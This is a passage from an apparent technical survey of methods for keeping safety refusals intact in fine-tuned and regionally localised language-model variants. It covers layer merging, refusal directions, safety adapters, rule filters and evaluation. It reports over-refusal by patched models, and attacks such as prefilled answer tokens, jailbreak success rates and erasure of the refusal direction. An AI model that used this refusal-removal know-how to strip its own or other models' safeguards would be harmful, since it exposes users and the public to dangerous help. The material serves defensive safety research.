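Arazzi and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, got much weaker results from CSULoRA. It lowered average compliance only from 54.1% to 43.6% on adapters for eight professional fields. They think that one fixed set of safety directions can't suit every adapter. When they compared adapters trained with and without safety examples, the corrections needed in different fields were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. Their own method, NeWTral, trains a network on such pairs of adapters to predict a separate correction for each adapter. It cut average compliance from about 70% to 13% and mostly preserved the adapters' expertise, but it started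 from pretrained models, and each model needs its own trained network.

### Replacing selected layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use Safe LoRA's similarity test to find suspect layers, then blend those layers with a separate safety adapter:

D_merged = αD + (1 − α)D_safe.

The developer trains the safety adapter once, on up to 2,500 public examples, and can reuse it for every variant of the same parent. That suits a family of regional variants, but the researchers tested only adapters for mathematics, medicine and telecommunications. The table shows the share of harmful requests, taken from a test called DirectHarm, that drew unsafe answers after the models were trained on school mathematics.

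| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: maths | Llama: unsafe | Qwen-2.5-7B: maths | Qwen: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| LoRA without protection | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 77.4% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

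SafeMERGE made both models safer than their parents with no loss in mathematics. Mixing safety examples into the training data was nearly as effective, and may be enough for a developer who controls that data. When Djuhera and colleagues chose SafeMERGE's layers by how far they had moved instead of by direction, Llama's mathematics score fell to 42.1%. They did not test the models against jailbreaks.

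Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, restore individual weights instead of layers. They copy back the parent's values for the weights that best restore the parent's response to harmful prompts, then undo some of the copying if performance on the new task drops. Across 125 fine-tuned models, the rate of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.93%. But 100 of those models had harmful examples in their training data. Among the 25 trained on clean data, only versions of Mistral 7B had become noticeably less safe, so the average gives little evidence of how well the method repairs the effects of benign fine-tuning.

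### Using the shape of the loss

Bach and colleagues' curvature-aware restoration, published in November 2025, looks for a change that makes harmful answers less likely and barely affects the new skill. It uses one set of harmful examples and another of ordinary task examples. The update is

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harm.

Moving the weights along the gradient ∇L_harm raises the loss on harmful text fastest, which makes the model less likely to write such text. H describes the curvature of the loss on the task examples, or how sharply that loss rises as the weights move in each direction. If the gradient is 1 in two directions, and the curvature is 10 in the first and 1 in the second, the method moves the weights by 0.1 in the first direction, where a larger step would hurt performance on the task, and by 1 in the second. H is too large to compute for a whole model, so the researchers approximate it and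 change only the adapter.

They also report that the pattern of six models' losses on harmful examples stayed much the same after fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.995, while the pattern on ordinary examples changed a great deal. This fits the view that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour instead of erasing it, but the evidence is indirect because loss measures how probable a text is under the model, not whether the model refuses.

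After the models were trained on Dolly, the method reduced the share of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It also recovered most of the truthfulness lost in training. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had fallen from 56.3 to 44.5, and the method raised it to 53.3.

The repaired refusals were still shallow. When Bach and colleagues supplied the first four tokens of each answer, the attack succeeded 47.4% of the time against the Llama parent, 78.4% against the unprotected variant and 63.0% against the repaired variant. The repair recovered about 93% of the safety lost on ordinary requests but only half of the lost resistance to this attack.

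### Patching public variants

Most of these experiments use adapters that the researchers trained themselves, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) tested models that other people had released on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi started with about 2,700 variants of four popular models with 1 to 2 billion weights, filtered them by keyword, used an AI judge to score their documentation, and chose a varied set by hand. The final comparison covered eight variants of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, some of them deliberately unsafe. Because the sample isn't random, its averages don't show how much safety a typical public variant loses.

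The patch reverses the sign of the edit that Arditi and colleagues used to erase refusal:

D = λv(vᵀW),

where v is a safety direction computed from the instruction-tuned parent and W is the parent's weight matrix. In the one-matrix example, it adds λ times the parent's refusal score. At λ = 0.2, the main setting for the small models, a variant's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, or from −0.6 to −0.4, which is still too low for a refusal. The real patch changes matrices in every layer, so its effects can accumulate.

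The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Measure | Llama parent | Variants | Patched | Qwen parent | Variants | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Refusing help with cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Accepting harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

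The Llama variants scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the parent, and the patch raised their scores by 8.5 points. But Han and Takahashi counted the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B as one of the eight variants, and it never had the parent's safety training. Excluding that model, the average loss is 3.1 points. The Qwen variants hadn't become less safe on average. Their main problem was over-refusal, which the patch made slightly worse.

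The increase in over-refusal grew with model size. In four variants of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, safety rose by 5.6 points, but the score for accepting harmless requests fell by 7.6. On the Llama variants, RESTA raised safety by 5.9 points, less than the other method did, but slightly reduced over-refusal, so neither method was clearly better.

The patch's effect also depends on the harmless examples used to compute v. Vikhr-Instruct, a Russian-language variant, was already safer than its Llama parent, and the standard patch mostly made it refuse more harmless requests. When the harmless examples were ordinary Alpaca instructions, the patch slightly reduced over-refusal instead.

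All the safety gains are uncertain because the three AI judges all agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. For the small models, using one judge instead of a majority vote could turn the average safety gain into a loss.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, challenge the assumption behind projection. They trained five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. They applied the formula (I − UUᵀ)D, taking U from the directions that alignment or safety training had changed most. Harmful answers became less severe, but mathematics scores also fell. Removing these directions reduced harm about as much as removing random ones, but lowered mathematics scores more.

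In a separate test, keeping only the part of an update along the main alignment directions preserved more of the benefit of a mathematics update, and more of the damage from a harmful one, than keeping the part along random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which any training has a large effect.

This is strong evidence against a set of weight directions that holds only safety, but it doesn't rule out selective methods. Ponkshe and colleagues removed the same fraction of directions throughout the model, whereas Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE correct only some layers. Such methods could work by weakening the update where it does the most harm for the least benefit. How well that works would depend on the adapter. A language adapter affects the wording of every answer, so it may overlap with refusals more than a mathematics adapter does.

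### Safety directions in other languages

Safety tests of these methods mainly used English prompts, so how well the methods work for a regional variant depends partly on whether languages share the same safety directions. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that languages largely share them where the model already refuses reliably. A direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also controlled refusals in the other languages.

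*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found that the English refusal direction, which worked well in Belarusian, was less effective in Bashkir and Tajik. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it lowered compliance only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model's internal activity also separated harmful from harmless requests much less clearly in these two languages than in English.

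Erasing the direction computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts did not increase compliance even in that language, which suggests that neither direction controlled refusal. Projection can preserve only refusals that the parent model already makes, so a developer would first have to teach the model to refuse in a language like Tajik.

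## Keeping local rules separate from shared safety behaviour

A developer who serves many countries might want to build each variant from separate parts, with one adapter for the language, another for local law, and refusals that every variant inherits from the parent model. If a country changed its law, the developer could replace only the legal adapter. This design works only if the parts don't interfere with one another.

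### Adding several adapters at once

If the parent model's refusal score is 1.0, a language adapter and a law adapter that each lower it by 0.6 are safe alone but unsafe together, as in the merging example. If three adapters each lower the score by 0.4, every pair passes with a score of 0.2, but all three together fail with a score of −0.2.

Comparing the adapters' weights might not reveal the problem. Let u be the refusal direction and let v₁ and v₂ be two other directions, all of length one and at right angles to one another. Two adapters that respond equally to the same request could write

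B₁ = −0.6u + 3v₁

B₂ = −0.6u + 3v₂.

The two updates have a cosine similarity of 0.36/9.36, or about 0.04, so they are almost at right angles. Most of each update handles something the other doesn't, such as grammar or legal terms, but the small part they share weakens refusal.

Adapters in different layers can also interact in ways that neither shows alone. If the language adapter adds D₁ to one layer and the law adapter adds D₂ to the next, a simplified two-layer model gives

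(W₂ + D₂)(W₁ + D₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂D₁x + D₂W₁x + D₂D₁x.

The last term appears only when both adapters are in place. Suppose the first term gives a refusal score of 1.0, the second and third each lower it by 0.3, and the last lowers it by 0.5. The model scores 0.7 with either adapter alone. Adding the two separate effects would predict 0.4 with both, but the actual score is −0.1. The last term could also raise the score, so the developer has to test the adapters together.

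Loading one adapter at a time avoids these interactions. The developer trains one adapter for each country on both its language and its law, which repeats some work. For 20 countries that share eight languages, this takes 20 adapters, and improving one language means retraining the adapter of every country that uses it. Using separate adapters for languages and laws takes 28, eight for languages and 20 for laws, but each improvement means retraining only one. Testing is no easier with separate adapters, because 20 combinations are still in use and retraining a language adapter changes several of them.

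### Safety as an adapter of its own

Refusals can also be trained into an adapter. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies, using instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For comparison, they also trained all the weights, either on the same data alone or on that data mixed with 12,000 general examples. The table shows how often jailbreaks from one test succeeded, along with scores for knowledge and mathematics.

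| Training | Llama: jailbreaks | Llama: knowledge | Llama: maths | Qwen: jailbreaks | Qwen: knowledge | Qwen: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 18.30% | 54.5 | 45.8 | 40.05% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Safety adapter | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 | 7.80% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 | 0.05% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| All weights, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.4 | 42.0 | 16.25% | 68.8 | 61.4 |

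The adapter stopped most jailbreaks and only slightly reduced the models' knowledge and mathematical ability. It harmed Mistral slightly more than Llama, lowering Mistral's knowledge score from 56.8 to 53.4. Full training on safety data alone made the models safer still, but it sharply lowered Llama's knowledge score, and models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

Mou and colleagues attribute the result to how much the update to each weight matrix overlaps with the matrix itself. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each. On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), the largest overlap was typically below 0.1 for the adapter and above 0.4 for full training.

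This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap between two random sets of eight directions would be about 0.04, so a value below 0.1 may not be far above chance. The measure also compares the safety adapter only with the parent. A language adapter could also avoid the parent's strongest directions and still overlap with the safety adapter.

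The models' internal activity gives more direct evidence. The safety adapter shifted that activity less than full training did on harmless requests, and more on jailbreaks. In the one-matrix example, this would happen if the adapter's response Ax were small for harmless requests and large for harmful ones.

Mou and colleagues also trained Llama adapters on finance and on code. Both overlapped more with the parent's main directions than the safety adapter did, and both harmed the parent's general performance more. A language adapter might behave the same way, but the researchers didn't train one, and they didn't combine the safety adapter with an adapter for another subject.

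One study added safety training in stages, with 15 types of jailbreak split into three groups. Llama's jailbreak rate fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.75%, then 1.5%, while its knowledge score dropped by less than a point. The stages all had the same aim, and each built on the one before, so later training could adjust to earlier changes. When national teams train adapters separately, the adapters can't adjust to one another in this way.

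Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that a rank-one safety adapter made three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights about as safe as full training did, while preserving most of their reasoning ability. But when they tried LoRA on an instruction-tuned model, it did not avoid the trade-off between safety and ability, which conflicts with Mou and colleagues' results.

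Their theory offers a reason. It predicts that damage to an existing ability grows with the adapter's surplus rank and shrinks with the number of dimensions the ability depends on:

damage ∝ (rank used − rank needed) / dimensions of the ability.

If refusal needs rank 1 and a developer uses rank 9, an ability that depends on 100 dimensions is harmed ten times as much as one that depends on 1,000. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning depends on many dimensions and that following instructions depends on fewer. However, the two teams used different safety data, which may also explain the conflict. A developer can't assume that a safety adapter will leave an ordinary chat model's abilities intact.

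### Exceptions that leave other domains alone

Local law sometimes requires a narrow exception to the parent model's behaviour. In *PALETTE*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) designed a method for a similar problem, in which a provider has checked a professional's credentials and wants the model to answer questions in that person's field that it would normally refuse. Ten fields can be combined in 1,024 ways, so the researchers wanted to train one adapter per field and add together the ones a user needs, rather than train one for every combination.

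For this to work, each adapter must do almost nothing outside its own field. Training therefore includes harmless requests and harmful requests from other fields, and penalises any change to the parent's internal activity h on them:

‖h_adapted(x) − h_parent(x)‖².

If every adapter keeps this close to zero, a request in one field triggers only that field's adapter, and a request outside all of these fields gets the parent model's usual response. The table shows how well this held for Llama 3.1 8B, measured by the share of questions the model refused in the fields where it was still meant to refuse.

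| Exception | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | – | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | – | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | – | 85.2% |

Most refusals survived, but an exception for chemistry lowered refusals in biology by 18 points, and one for cybersecurity lowered general refusals by 14. Those are large losses for behaviour that every country is supposed to share. In another test, adding two adapters together left refusals in the remaining fields close to the parent model's.

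When Tan and colleagues left a closely related field out of the training examples, the model refused less reliably in that field, while leaving out a distant one usually made no difference. They caution that closely related fields or conflicting rules may need an additional way to resolve conflicts.

The method can also add a restriction. In one test, a publisher for Arab readers had to avoid subjects such as pork and alcohol. With the adapter, Llama 2 7B responded correctly to 86.2% of the requests it should refuse, up from 34.5%, and it still handled every permitted request correctly.

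This approach works better for an adapter that teaches a legal rule than for one that teaches a language. A rule about tenancy or elections covers a limited subject, so a developer can collect requests on other subjects and train the adapter not to change the model's responses to them. A Ukrainian adapter has to affect every response to a request in Ukrainian, including a request for help making a nerve agent. The developer could still train it to preserve the parent model's refusals, but not by making it inactive on those requests.

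### Protecting the safety adapter

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, propose a way to predict which adapters will conflict from the first 10% of their training. They define an adapter's retention as the share of its benefit that survives a merge:

retention = (merged score − parent's score) / (adapter's score alone − parent's score).

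Suppose the parent refuses 60% of harmful requests, the parent with a safety adapter refuses 90%, and adding a language adapter lowers that to 66%. Only 6 of the 30 percentage points gained from the safety adapter remain, so its retention is 20%. If the language adapter keeps all of its own benefit, the average retention is 60%, even though most of the added safety is gone. Tang and colleagues therefore advise developers to report the worst result as well as the average and to treat safety as a protected domain. When their predictor indicates a serious conflict, the recommendation is to keep the adapters separate and send each request to the appropriate one.

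They also warn that two adapters can conflict even when their weights are nearly at right angles, for example when one changes the internal activity that the other relies on. The two-layer formula shows how this can happen. Their predictor therefore also compares the adapters' training gradients and effects on internal activity.

The paper's results come from a simulator and small pilot runs, so they don't show how often real adapters conflict or how well the predictor would work in practice. The advice about worst cases doesn't depend on those results, because an average can hide a loss of safety however often such losses occur.

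Sending each request to one adapter is also less useful for a regional variant than for a set of unrelated skills. The model may not need the safety adapter for a mathematics question, but it needs both the language and the safety behaviour for a dangerous question in Ukrainian.

### Local rules in the instructions

A developer can write the rule into the system prompt instead of using a law adapter. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow "safety configs", plain descriptions of what the model should and shouldn't do. An authorised user can change the description without retraining the model. This training gave substantially better control than methods such as in-context alignment, which steers a model through its prompt without changing its weights.

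The developer trains the model once to follow such descriptions, so every country can use the same weights. Lawyers can read the rule, and an official can correct it the day a law changes. But a small model may follow instructions less reliably in a language it handles poorly, and a jailbreak can target the rule directly.

Instructions can affect refusals too. Llama 2 7B's default system prompt preserved many refusals even after Arditi and colleagues erased the model's refusal direction. A developer who replaces a protective prompt with a list of local rules could therefore weaken safety without changing the weights.

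Local information in a prompt can also affect answers to requests that have nothing to do with location. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 100 such open-ended requests and told them the user was in one of 193 countries. They counted how many answers mentioned the country or a place in it. For example, when they told Qwen3-8B the user was in Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, it described time as a tide in Kiribati.

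Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the location in 0.04% of its answers when it wasn't given one. This rose to 21.6% with the location in the system prompt, and to 31.7% with the location in both the system prompt and a user profile. With the location only in the system prompt, the rate was 6.7% for Qwen3-8B and 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The form of the prompt had its own effect. When Col and Chan gave the location as "Unknown" in both places, Llama still produced location references in 2.9% of its answers, sometimes treating "Unknown" as a real place. The system prompt also told models to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged them to add local details. A differently worded prompt might therefore cause less leakage.

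Col and Chan searched only for place names, so they would have missed subtler changes, such as a different cultural framing. They also didn't test whether a location changes the facts a model states or the requests it refuses. Training LoRA adapters to give neutral answers barely changed leakage in Llama and increased it in Qwen, so adding another adapter may not solve the problem.

A developer could supply a local rule only for the requests it concerns, but the system would then need a reliable way to recognise those requests.

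### A filter built from regional rules

A separate model can check requests and answers against local rules, leaving the main model's weights and instructions unchanged. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a filter from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. These include draft laws and official guidelines as well as laws in force. GPT-5 extracted rules from each source in its original language, and AI models then wrote examples that followed or broke them.

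The larger version, BabelGuard-7B, takes a rule along with the text to check. It judges whether the text breaks the rule, identifies the rule and explains its decision in English. The table compares it with three other filters on simple requests, on requests that resemble ordinary professional enquiries, and on answers that Zhao and colleagues deliberately made hard to judge. Only the first two filters in the table received the relevant rule with each text.

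| Filter | Simple violations caught | Disguised violations caught | Violating answers caught | Lawful requests on similar subjects blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 97% | 49% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 44% | 0% |
| BabelGuard-1.5B | 83% | 57% | 21% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 3% | 0% |

BabelGuard-7B caught almost all the violating requests but only half of the violating answers. Part of its advantage over Qwen3Guard comes from having the rule, and it had also trained on examples from the same collection. The labels are also imperfect, since human reviewers agreed with them 81.6% of the time on average.

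False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests of the disguised kind and 100 of them break a rule. At the measured rates, BabelGuard-7B would catch 97 of the 100 and block 171 of the 900 lawful requests. Most ordinary requests don't come close to breaking a law, so it would probably block a much smaller share of them.

The filter checks whether a text fits a written rule, not whether a service complies with the law. Zhao and colleagues make this distinction and describe adapting the filter to a completely new legal system as an open problem. Ukrainian is not one of the filter's 13 language settings, so Siaivo's developers would have to add and test their own rules.

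A filter also doesn't fix the main model's weaknesses. If a language adapter has made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, a filter that checks only election law won't stop it from helping someone make a poison.

### OpenAI's localisation policy

None of these designs settles which behaviour a country should be allowed to change. OpenAI addressed this for its own models in February 2026 with a policy that sets fixed limits on every deployment, including those it builds with governments. Its models may not enable severe harms such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance, and no one may use them to exclude or manipulate people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic processes.

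In the policy, OpenAI also promises that localisation in products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, will not change the substance or balance of the facts, though it may change the language or tone. If the law requires the model to leave something out in these products, each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. The answer must also identify any information that OpenAI has added.

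These promises don't cover every service that uses an OpenAI model. A ministry that builds its own assistant on one would have to respect the fixed limits, but OpenAI hasn't promised that the ministry's assistant will tell users when it leaves out content for legal reasons.

The promises can also conflict. If a law bans only criticism of the government, an answer that omits this criticism is not balanced, even if it discloses the omission. Following local law is also in the company's interest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists protection from legal harm as one of its aims.

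OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the revision is meant to help models use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. The new version also adds a default that models follow relevant social norms.

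This arrangement is compatible with the February policy, since a developer can add a local rule but can't remove OpenAI's limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. But the general principles allow different rules on local omissions, so they don't by themselves confirm that the February promises still apply unchanged.

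### One election rule in three designs

In this invented example, countries A and B share a language and both vote in two days. Country A bans publishing opinion polls in the three days before an election, and country B has no such rule. Under a policy like OpenAI's, a variant should respond as follows.

| Request | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| The latest polls for the national election | Leaves out the figures and explains that electoral law restricts them until the vote | Gives the figures with their dates and sources |
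| The result of the last election | Gives the result | Gives the same result |
| A message telling a rival party's supporters the wrong voting day | Refuses | Refuses |

With separate adapters, both countries load the language adapter and country A adds one for its election rule. The developer trains the second adapter on questions about current polls, with answers that disclose the omission. The training data also needs closely related requests whose answers the adapter should not change, such as questions about voting hours, past results and polls abroad. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the adapter is most likely to cause unintended changes on these related requests.

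The two countries now run different weights. Suppose each adapter lowers the refusal score for the message about the wrong voting day by 0.6. Country B's variant, with one adapter, would still refuse at 0.4, but country A's, with both, would comply at −0.2. Country A would then have the stricter election law and the variant that helps mislead voters. Testing the two adapters separately would miss this. The operator also has to unload the election adapter when voting ends, because it has no built-in end date.

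If the rule is given as an instruction, country A's system prompt tells the model not to report current polls for the national election until voting ends, and to explain why. Both countries use the same weights, and the operator can change the date by editing a sentence. However, a user may persuade the model to ignore the rule. The model might also apply it too widely and withhold polls for a foreign election. Col and Chan's findings make such spillover plausible, but they don't show how often it would happen with a legal rule.

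With a filter, the main model gives both countries the same answer, and country A's service checks the request and the answer before the user sees anything. A direct question about the latest polls should be easy to catch. A request for a campaign speech is harder, because the request doesn't mention polls but the speech might quote one. BabelGuard-7B missed half of the difficult violating answers. The filter might also block a lawful question about why the polls were wrong last time. When the filter removes an answer, the service can replace it with a notice that names the law.

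Instructions or a filter are easier to change than an adapter when a rule is short and has an end date, and neither alters the weights behind the model's refusals. The developer could use one language adapter in both countries, put country A's rule in the system prompt and add a filter in case the model ignores it. Country A's version still needs its own test with the message about the wrong voting day, because the added instruction could change how the model responds.

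## How to test a family of variants

Suppose a developer supports twelve languages, eight legal settings and five domains, such as health and taxation. If any language can go with any legal setting and any domain, the family has 12 × 8 × 5 = 480 combinations. Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so any combination could be less safe than its parent. The developer can't test all 480 in depth, so the test procedure has to find the less safe ones without raising dozens of false alarms.

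### Comparing a variant with its parent

A variant's compliance rate means little without the parent's rate on the same test. Both models should answer the same prompts with the same settings for randomness and answer length, and the same judge should score the answers. Identical settings can still affect two models differently. In one of Nikkumbh and colleagues' tests, a limit of 256 tokens cut short 35.5% of the parent's Korean answers but at most 6.5% of the fine-tuned models' answers. A judge could miss harmful text that was cut from the parent's answers, which would make the variant look worse by comparison. The researchers regenerated the answers with a higher limit and got the same overall result.

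The developer should test the exact system that users will reach, including its adapters, system prompt, filter and any compression of the weights. Compression alone made R1 1776 refuse topics it had discussed at full precision.

Comparing the parent with itself also helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples of answers from one model. Since the true difference is zero, any sizeable difference points to noise or a fault in the set-up. A deliberately uncensored variant is the opposite check, because a working test should fail it.

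The prompts should cover English, the local language and other languages that users may write in. After Nikkumbh and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Global on English, Korean and Chinese, the share of answers to harmful requests that their guard flagged rose by 11.7 percentage points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese, none of which were in the training data. No speakers of these three languages checked the guard's results, so the sizes of the increases are uncertain. When the researchers removed the Korean examples from the training data, the guard still flagged about 18% of Korean answers, compared with 5.2% for the parent model.

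Refusals, over-refusal, honesty and ability each need separate tests. Nikkumbh and colleagues tried to protect refusals by adding 47 of the parent's refusals to the training data, with five copies of each. In two runs, 6.2% of Korean answers were flagged, close to the parent's rate. But those models refused about 15% of harmless English requests, compared with 9.6% for the parent and 6% for the unprotected variants. A test with only harmful requests would not have shown this increase in over-refusal.

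### Prompts about local harms

Translating one set of English prompts lets a developer compare the same request across languages, but the translated prompts cover only the harms on the English list. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud involving *jeonse*, a large lump-sum deposit that tenants pay in South Korea. A swindler might ask how to forge the property register so that tenants don't see earlier mortgages. Translating a generic English request about scams would not produce that question.

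XL-SafetyBench covers ten countries, with one language each. For each country, it includes 25 kinds of harm shared by all ten and 25 local ones, with three requests for each kind. Two native speakers per country chose the requests from AI-written candidates. An attacker model then disguised each request in three ways, using three other models to find disguises that worked, giving 450 attack prompts per country.

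On average, ten leading models from early 2026 complied with 34.5% of the American prompts, 52.8% of the South Korean prompts and 57.0% of the Emirati prompts. Because each country has its own language, these figures can't separate the effect of country from that of language.

The models complied with 45.3% of attacks about local harms and 44.2% of those about shared harms. The gap may be small because prompts about shared harms also mentioned local banks, apps and laws. Choi and colleagues didn't run translated English prompts for comparison. Their results therefore support using local prompts to cover more harms, but they don't show that a translated test underestimates a model's compliance rate.

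A separate part of the benchmark, which gives stronger evidence about local knowledge, contains 1,000 ordinary tasks with a local taboo or legal risk hidden in the details, such as using red ink for name tags in South Korea. The ten models recognised 83.2% of the problems when a short question raised them directly, but only 49.9% when they were hidden in a longer task. Grok 4.20's rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. The hidden version also differed in length and framing, but the gap suggests that a quiz about local rules would overstate how well a variant applies them.

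Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries. The best, South Korea's EXAONE, recognised 30% of the hidden problems, and most recognised fewer than 15%. A developer can't assume that a model trained on a country's text will recognise that country's taboos.

A test that covers local rules also has to define the right response. *SAFEWORLD* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,775 questions based on customs and laws in 50 countries, sorted by the response they call for.

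| Situation | Expected response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The plan breaks a rule in a named place | Point out the rule | Flying a drone in a Tokyo park |
| The plan may break rules in several places, and the user names none | Cover the places where it would | Painting a mural opposite a historic landmark |
| The user compares or judges different groups' rules | Avoid a direct answer | Asking whether a fine in China for arguing loudly is excessive |
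| The plan breaks no rule | Help without a warning | An 18-year-old buying cannabis legally in Alberta |

GPT-4-turbo gave the expected type of response 28.4% of the time, barely better than the 25% from random guessing. It scored 26.7% when given the relevant rules. A model with 7 billion weights scored 73.1% after training on similar examples. These models are now old, but the result is still a reason to test both whether a variant knows a rule and whether it acts on it.

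GPT-4-turbo also wrote the list of rules, which other models and human reviewers then checked. Some of the expected responses are doubtful. In one SafeWorld question, a visitor to Thailand with foot odour asks how to handle the custom of removing shoes without being rude. The expected response is a refusal, although a helpful answer seems harmless. Local reviewers should approve the expected responses, and a lawyer should date every legal item so that the developer knows when to check it again.

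If the system includes a filter, the filter also needs testing with local prompts. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues argue in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that testing filters for Southeast Asian languages with machine-translated English data misses local nuances.

### Broken models and unreliable judges

Like *AfriGuard*, Choi and colleagues checked whether models looked safe only because their replies were too poor to help. The table shows their results for four national models.

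| Model | Complied with the attack | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
| EXAONE-236B (South Korea) | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

Param2 properly refused only 3.1% of the attacks, although its compliance rate alone makes it look safer than Sarvam. CroissantLLM's figures leave out 100 of its 450 prompts, mostly because they were too long for the model to process.

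Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety tests should start from a model that does its intended job well. Four of their five training datasets have answers that a program can check. They produced 400 checkpoints from four models, four adapter settings and five passes through each dataset. The checkpoints with the highest task accuracy, which a developer would be most likely to release, generally came from the last pass. They tested the checkpoints on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections and measured how coherent the responses were.

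One study scored models trained on Alpaca with two judges, one for harmful content and one for compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness because some answers addressed a dangerous request without giving dangerous help. In Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and last pass while compliance rose, so a developer could report either an improvement or a decline in safety for the same model, depending on the judge.

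Broken answers caused larger errors. The judge for harmful content labelled many single-letter replies unsafe, but a judge that checks for usable help should count them as non-compliance. A broken model can therefore look dangerous or safe, depending on the judge.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to another language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

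where T is the number of tokens. Garbled text usually scores high. They used GPT-2, which suits English, so a Ukrainian variant would need a scoring model that handles Ukrainian well. Perplexity can also miss text that repeats itself, because repetition is easy to predict. Two of the national models that Choi and colleagues tested, ALIA-40B and Lucie-7B, sometimes fell into long repetitive loops.

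A judge can distort a comparison even when both models write fluently. Suppose the parent and the variant each give harmful answers to 5% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of those. It wrongly flags 2% of the parent's safe answers but 7% of the variant's, because the variant has a different style. The measured rates are then

parent: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

variant: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.07 = 11.2%.

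The variant appears almost five points worse, although only its style has changed. To detect this, Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend running the same judge on answers to harmless prompts. If the judge's reaction to style caused the whole rise on harmless Korean prompts in their main experiment, the real increase in harm would be about 7.2 points instead of 12.7.

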